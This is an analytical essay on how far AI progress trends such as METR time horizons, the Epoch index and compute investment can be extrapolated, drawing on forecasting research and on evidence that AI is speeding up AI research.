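Combining such trends can mislead if the measures were selected for exponential growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fit exponential curves to AI measures and compare 12 of the doubling times with Moore's law. Nine of the 12 are shorter than two years, including those for the MMLU example above, the computing power used for training, private investment and the number of new AI companies. However, the 12 come from a set of 298 fits from which they kept only those that showed reasonably clear exponential growth, so a measure that had levelled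 off could not have been included.

They then project that by 2030, AI will have roughly 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. The projection extends the 80 percent time horizons of ten GPT models, so it forecasts the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. If GPT-4 could manage one-minute tasks at that reliability, a factor of 5,000 would mean tasks of 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. That would be an important development, but the data don't show that it would make AI 5,000 times more capable.

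How many times as capable GPT-5 is as GPT-4 depends on the measure. The two projections together imply that it is 25 times as capable. The same paper also cites a framework that scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, in which GPT-4 gets 27 percent and GPT-5 gets 57, a ratio of about 2. On the Epoch index the scores are 126 and 150, a ratio of 1.2, which would change if Epoch AI chose a different zero point for its scale. None of these ratios is the true one, because capability has no unit. By Lee's figures, GPT-5's horizon was 5,400 times GPT-2's, but few people would say they know what it means for GPT-5 to be 5,400 times as intelligent.

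O'Neill and colleagues did not fit an exponential to the percentage scores, and nobody should, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100. A rise from 27 to 57 percent between March 2023 and August 2025 is a doubling about every 27 months, and at that rate the score would pass 100 percent in mid-2027.

The projection is also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. Across all 32 models in METR's data, the paper gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a range of 6.0 to 7.8. From GPT-4's release to the end of 2030, doubling every 7.8 months gives growth by a factor of about 4,000, while doubling every 6.0 months gives a factor of about 49,000.

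### Lu's efficiency doublings

Lu argues that Moore's law mattered mainly as a shared expectation that organised an industry's investment around repeated improvements. AI needs a similar expectation, in Lu's view, because scaling has diminishing returns and will stay affordable only if efficiency keeps doubling. Efficiency here means the useful computation a developer gets from each unit of energy, which better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, leaner model designs or better software can increase.

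Lu turns this into a formula. Suppose a developer has the same energy budget every year and efficiency doubles b times a year. After t years, the share of the reducible loss that remains is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(b × t) − 1) / (b × ln 2))^(−κ)

The bracket is the total computing power so far, in units of the amount available at the start, and κ is the exponent that relates the reducible loss to computing power. Lu sets κ to 0.063. But by Lu's own formula for κ, the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla scaling law gives 0.178. It is also easy to replace the constant budget with one that grows by 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for investment in computing hardware. The share of the reducible loss that remains after ten years is then:

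| Assumption | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant budget, no efficiency gains | 86% | 65% |
| Constant budget, efficiency doubles every two years | 75% | 45% |
| Constant budget, efficiency doubles every 16 months | 69% | 35% |
| Budget grows 2.5 times a year, no efficiency gains | 56% | 19% |

Efficiency doublings help, but they are not required. Under either exponent, a budget that keeps growing at the recent rate reduces the loss more than doublings at the pace of Moore's law do. The exponent matters as much as the doublings. With the refit's exponent and no efficiency gains, the loss falls further than in Lu's version with efficiency doubling every 16 months. Lu's conclusion becomes convincing only once budgets stop growing. They have to stop eventually, since growing 2.5 times a year would turn a $1 billion budget into $9.5 trillion in ten years.

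The analogy is even weaker if Moore's law is treated as a shared expectation. Chipmakers and their suppliers could plan for the same generation of chips because they roughly agreed on its date and size. Lu concedes that AI has no agreed pace, citing a doubling every 16 months for one image-recognition task and about four doublings a year for the price of GPT-3.5's ability. A supplier can't design a machine around a range that wide. The slowdown in transistor density also shows that needing an improvement doesn't mean it will arrive.

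### The measures side by side

The price of a fixed level of ability is the AI measure closest to what Moore wrote about in 1965, while the time horizon most closely resembles the familiar straight line on a logarithmic chart. Neither trend has a cause as simple as the shrinking transistor, and nobody has shown that each increase in the time horizon makes the work cheaper.

| Measure | Pace | True zero? | Main drivers | Cost of each step | Ceiling |
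|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Doubled about every two years for decades | Yes | Smaller transistors, more research | Cheaper components, dearer factories | Physical limits |
| Time horizon | Doubles every three to seven months | Yes | Pretraining, RL, longer reasoning, tools | Unknown per task | The longest tasks in the test |
| Epoch index | 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025 | No | As for the time horizon | Unknown | None, if harder tests keep coming |
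| Price of a fixed ability | Halves every three to four months | Yes | Smaller models, better software and chips, competition | Lower for users | The ability becomes obsolete |
| Model size for a fixed ability | Halves about every three months | Yes | Better data, longer training | More training tokens per parameter | The facts a model must store |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles about every 1.7 years | Yes | Denser and more specialised chips | Depends on chip prices | Physical limits |
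| Pretraining loss | No fixed doubling time | Yes, but the floor is unknown | Effective compute | 50 to 90 times the compute to halve the reducible part | The irreducible loss |

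## Judging how far a trend can be extrapolated

Other technologies besides computers have also improved at a steady exponential rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examines 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to solar panels and transistors. Many of them became cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, and computer hardware did so faster than the others.

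### How well simple rules have forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting rules by fitting each one to data up to a past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while in Wright's law, or the experience curve, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. An AI curve with more adjustable parameters may likewise fit past data well and still forecast badly.

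Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tied because the production of almost every technology also grew exponentially. If total output to date doubles every year, then "20 percent cheaper per doubling" and "20 percent cheaper per year" are the same forecast. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose yearly output had been doubling and then stays flat. Total output now takes two years to double, then four, then eight. Over those 14 years, Moore's law predicts a 96 percent fall in cost and Wright's law a 49 percent fall.

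Production rarely fell much in the 62 histories, so they offer little evidence about which law is right when it does. The two laws usually agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. This matters for AI because the well-known trends all come from years when spending and computing power grew quickly, so nobody has seen what happens to them when spending is flat.

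### A four-year forecast from five years of data

How wrong should one expect an extrapolation to be? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this for 53 technologies by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year starts from wherever the shock left off, so a bad year is never made up. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error is

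s² × (h + h²/T)

Here s is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead being forecast, and T is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term, h, grows because the shocks add up. The second, h²/T, comes from error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off every year.

If METR's time horizon starts at 16 hours, roughly the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every seven months, it will reach about 1,850 hours after four years, or nearly a year of full-time work. If s is 0.4, close to the 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM, then with four years to forecast and five years of data, the bracket is 7.2, the variance is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 1.07. A 90 percent range extends 1.64 standard deviations each way, which means multiplying or dividing the forecast by 5.8. That range runs from two months of work to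 more than five years.

That range is probably too narrow. Good and bad years tend to cluster, and the squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line would give s = 0.9 for something that grows as fast as the time horizon, but this extrapolates past DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. A rough calculation from the horizons of GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 0.7, some of which is measurement error.

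| Assumptions | Multiply or divide by | 90 percent range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.4, five years of data | 5.8 | 320 to 10,800 |
| The same, with variance doubled | 12 | 150 to 22,500 |
| s = 0.7, five years of data | 22 | 84 to 40,700 |
| s = 0.4, twenty years of data | 4.2 | 440 to 7,800 |

More historical data helps only to a limited extent, because the next four years will bring new shocks. Even if we knew the true growth rate exactly, the factor would be 3.7.

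The historical record also makes extrapolation look a little more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. O'Neill and colleagues also selected by hindsight, keeping only AI measures that had already grown exponentially.

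### Ceilings that early data can't reveal

An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage by which the curve falls below the original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The curve is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent below at 10 percent, and 50 percent below at half.

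The early part of such a curve therefore contains almost no information about where the ceiling is. METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide for that measurement alone to have revealed a shortfall of half. A quantity at half its ceiling has only one doubling left, so a series of later measurements would show the bend too late to be much use as a warning.

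A long exponential trend can be made up of many S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law this way, with each new technique taking over as an older one levels off. Anyone who expects such a trend to continue is assuming that another technique will be ready by the time the current one levels off.

Extrapolation failed for DRAM. Its cost fell by about 36 percent a year over the 37 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the cost per byte has now been flat for more than a decade. Under their simple formula, applied to the whole series, ten flat years in a row should have a chance of about one in 2,000, or one in 100 with the variance doubled. Among dozens of technologies, something that unlikely will happen occasionally, and Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks are too rare to spoil forecasts in general. But the formula assumes that the drift never changes, and it does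 change when memory cells stop getting cheaper as they shrink.

By contrast, AI capability has grown faster, with the Epoch Capabilities Index rising nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The steeper trend line was fitted to models released up to December 2025. Extending it from GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1 gives 158.6 for early March 2026, close to the 158.55 that Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro. The slower rate would have given 157.0, which is also within the range of uncertainty, so three months weren't enough to show which line was better.

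Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly, which favours keeping the old data rather than using only the recent, steeper part of a trend. Starting afresh increases the expected error. With one year of data instead of five, the bracket in their formula rises from 7.2 to 20 for a four-year forecast. On the other hand, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later models, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of its four measures. Several accelerating curves did about as well, and one of the eight goes to infinity on a finite date. Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give very different forecasts for 2030.

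Epoch AI's fourth measure didn't accelerate. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The three that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

This suggests that RL may follow its own S-curve. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the horizon, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizable share of computing budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL starts at 1 percent of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. RL would fill the whole budget after about five years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

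### What has to keep growing

A Google DeepMind report summarised by Inc. Russia lists four possible bottlenecks for scaling: electricity, the supply of hardware, data and a "latency wall". Money is another possible bottleneck, since most of the others depend on it.

Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) puts Alphabet's spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion in 2026. If that spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current annual US GDP. So growth in investment will almost certainly slow before 2030, even if AI is enormously profitable.

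Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A change in the mix of companies explains much of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has 90 percent of sales and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 percent and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Tenfold growth also cannot last, because revenue of $50 billion growing at that rate would overtake the world economy in under four years.

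Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. Assuming chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, the power needed for a run of the same duration grows 2.9 times a year. At that rate, it would rise from 200 megawatts to about 13 gigawatts in four years, the output of roughly 13 large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread training over several sites or let it run longer, but a rival may finish first if the run takes longer. Since new manufacturing processes now bring only modest power savings, most of the assumed efficiency gain would have to come from better chip design.

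Companies have to plan chip and memory factories years ahead. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a leading-edge factory that costs $15 billion to $20 billion today would cost $30 billion to $40 billion around 2030. The memory shortage of 2026 shows that demand can exceed supply long before anyone reaches a physical limit.

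Data may be the most flexible of these inputs. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss twice takes about 45 times as many tokens, so a training set of 50 trillion tokens would have to grow to more than 2,000 trillion. People have probably not written that much usable text. Genewein and colleagues think models may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations and by acting in the real world. This is most convincing in areas such as programming, where the results can be checked.

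The latency wall is the point past which adding chips hardly shortens a training run. Training proceeds in steps, each of which has to finish before the next begins, and chips need time to exchange their results.

Genewein and colleagues think it is possible that none of this stops progress before 2030. At their rate of tenfold growth a year, effective compute would then reach about a thousand times today's level within three years. They also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by 2030. If it did, existing capabilities could still spread rapidly for years as they became cheaper. Even if investment stopped growing, they estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least a factor of four each year. At a fourfold rate, something that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in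 ten.

### How the scaling sceptics have fared

In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict perplexity, not the abilities people care about. They also thought that developers were running short of good text and that competition was pushing them towards smaller models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker went further, arguing that training compute was an increasingly poor guide to performance because small models kept outperforming much larger ones from a few years before.

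Developments in 2025 supported the sceptics' view of where progress comes from. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute that year's gains largely to better training techniques that didn't require larger training runs. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Progress itself did not slow, though, and anyone who expected a plateau after reading the sceptics was wrong. Over roughly the first nine months of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10 to 25 percent.

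The retreat from larger runs may also have been temporary. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI was in a hurry because competitors were ahead in coding, and a smaller model was quicker because scaling up RL on a bigger one needs a lot of testing and high-quality data. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, and in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim about scaling *alone* is still untested, because no leading developer has relied on scaling alone.

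### AI's contribution to its own development

The chip industry kept Moore's law going by doubling its research effort about every ten years. AI developers may be able to add effort much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide, while the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI can replace researchers, the chip industry's history is a poor guide to future AI progress.

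So far AI replaces only part of what researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

The most detailed evidence comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, in which METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls and interviews described by The Indian Express. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier.

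These two figures can both be right. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets done twice as fast. But then the remaining 45 percent sets a limit. Even an infinite speed-up of the first part would raise the total only to 2.2 times, and the reported jump from 6 to 12 times would have added just 9 percent. Progress would speed up much more if AI took over some of the remaining work, such as choosing experiments. (The 12 may simply be too high, since people are bad at guessing how long a task would have taken them without help.)

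METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. But in the passages thezvi quotes, it also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The doubling was more than some informed people had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

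ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that an internal index built on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but a few months of data could easily miss a real speed-up of that size, so the index doesn't establish that progress was steady.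 DeepMind's report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

The same report shows how little a forecaster can learn from two data points. Agents handled 7.5 percent of code changes entirely on their own in April and 11.9 percent in September. That share would reach 90 percent in mid-2028 if it grew exponentially, in early 2030 if it followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, and in 2034 if it grew linearly.

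Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited faster gains to AI systems that help develop their successors, according to Mint. Newer models may have changed the situation by then, but a company also has reason to emphasize different things in a safety report than in a newspaper interview about catching up with rivals. OpenAI's evidence is no clearer, because the company attributes its faster pretraining gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation. Together, the three companies' evidence makes it likely that AI already speeds up AI research, but only Anthropic's points to a doubling.

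Whether the acceleration compounds matters more than its current size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.) Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the past 12 months. In a simple version of the arithmetic, every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace, so the next step takes 6 months, the one after that 3, then 1.5, and infinitely many steps fit into 12 months. If each step raises the pace by only 20 percent, they take five years. If the boosts shrink quickly enough, because ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips, the pace levels off at a higher rate.

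In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If each improvement is only 15% as large as the one before, an initial improvement of 1 never grows to a total of more than 1.18. Naam admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

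Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually bend any such curve into an S, but say the point where they set in is unknown. The next year should narrow this down. If the pace doubles with each step, Anthropic's index should rise at about four times its old rate between October 2026 and April 2027. With boosts of 20 percent, it should rise at about 2.4 times the old rate until August.
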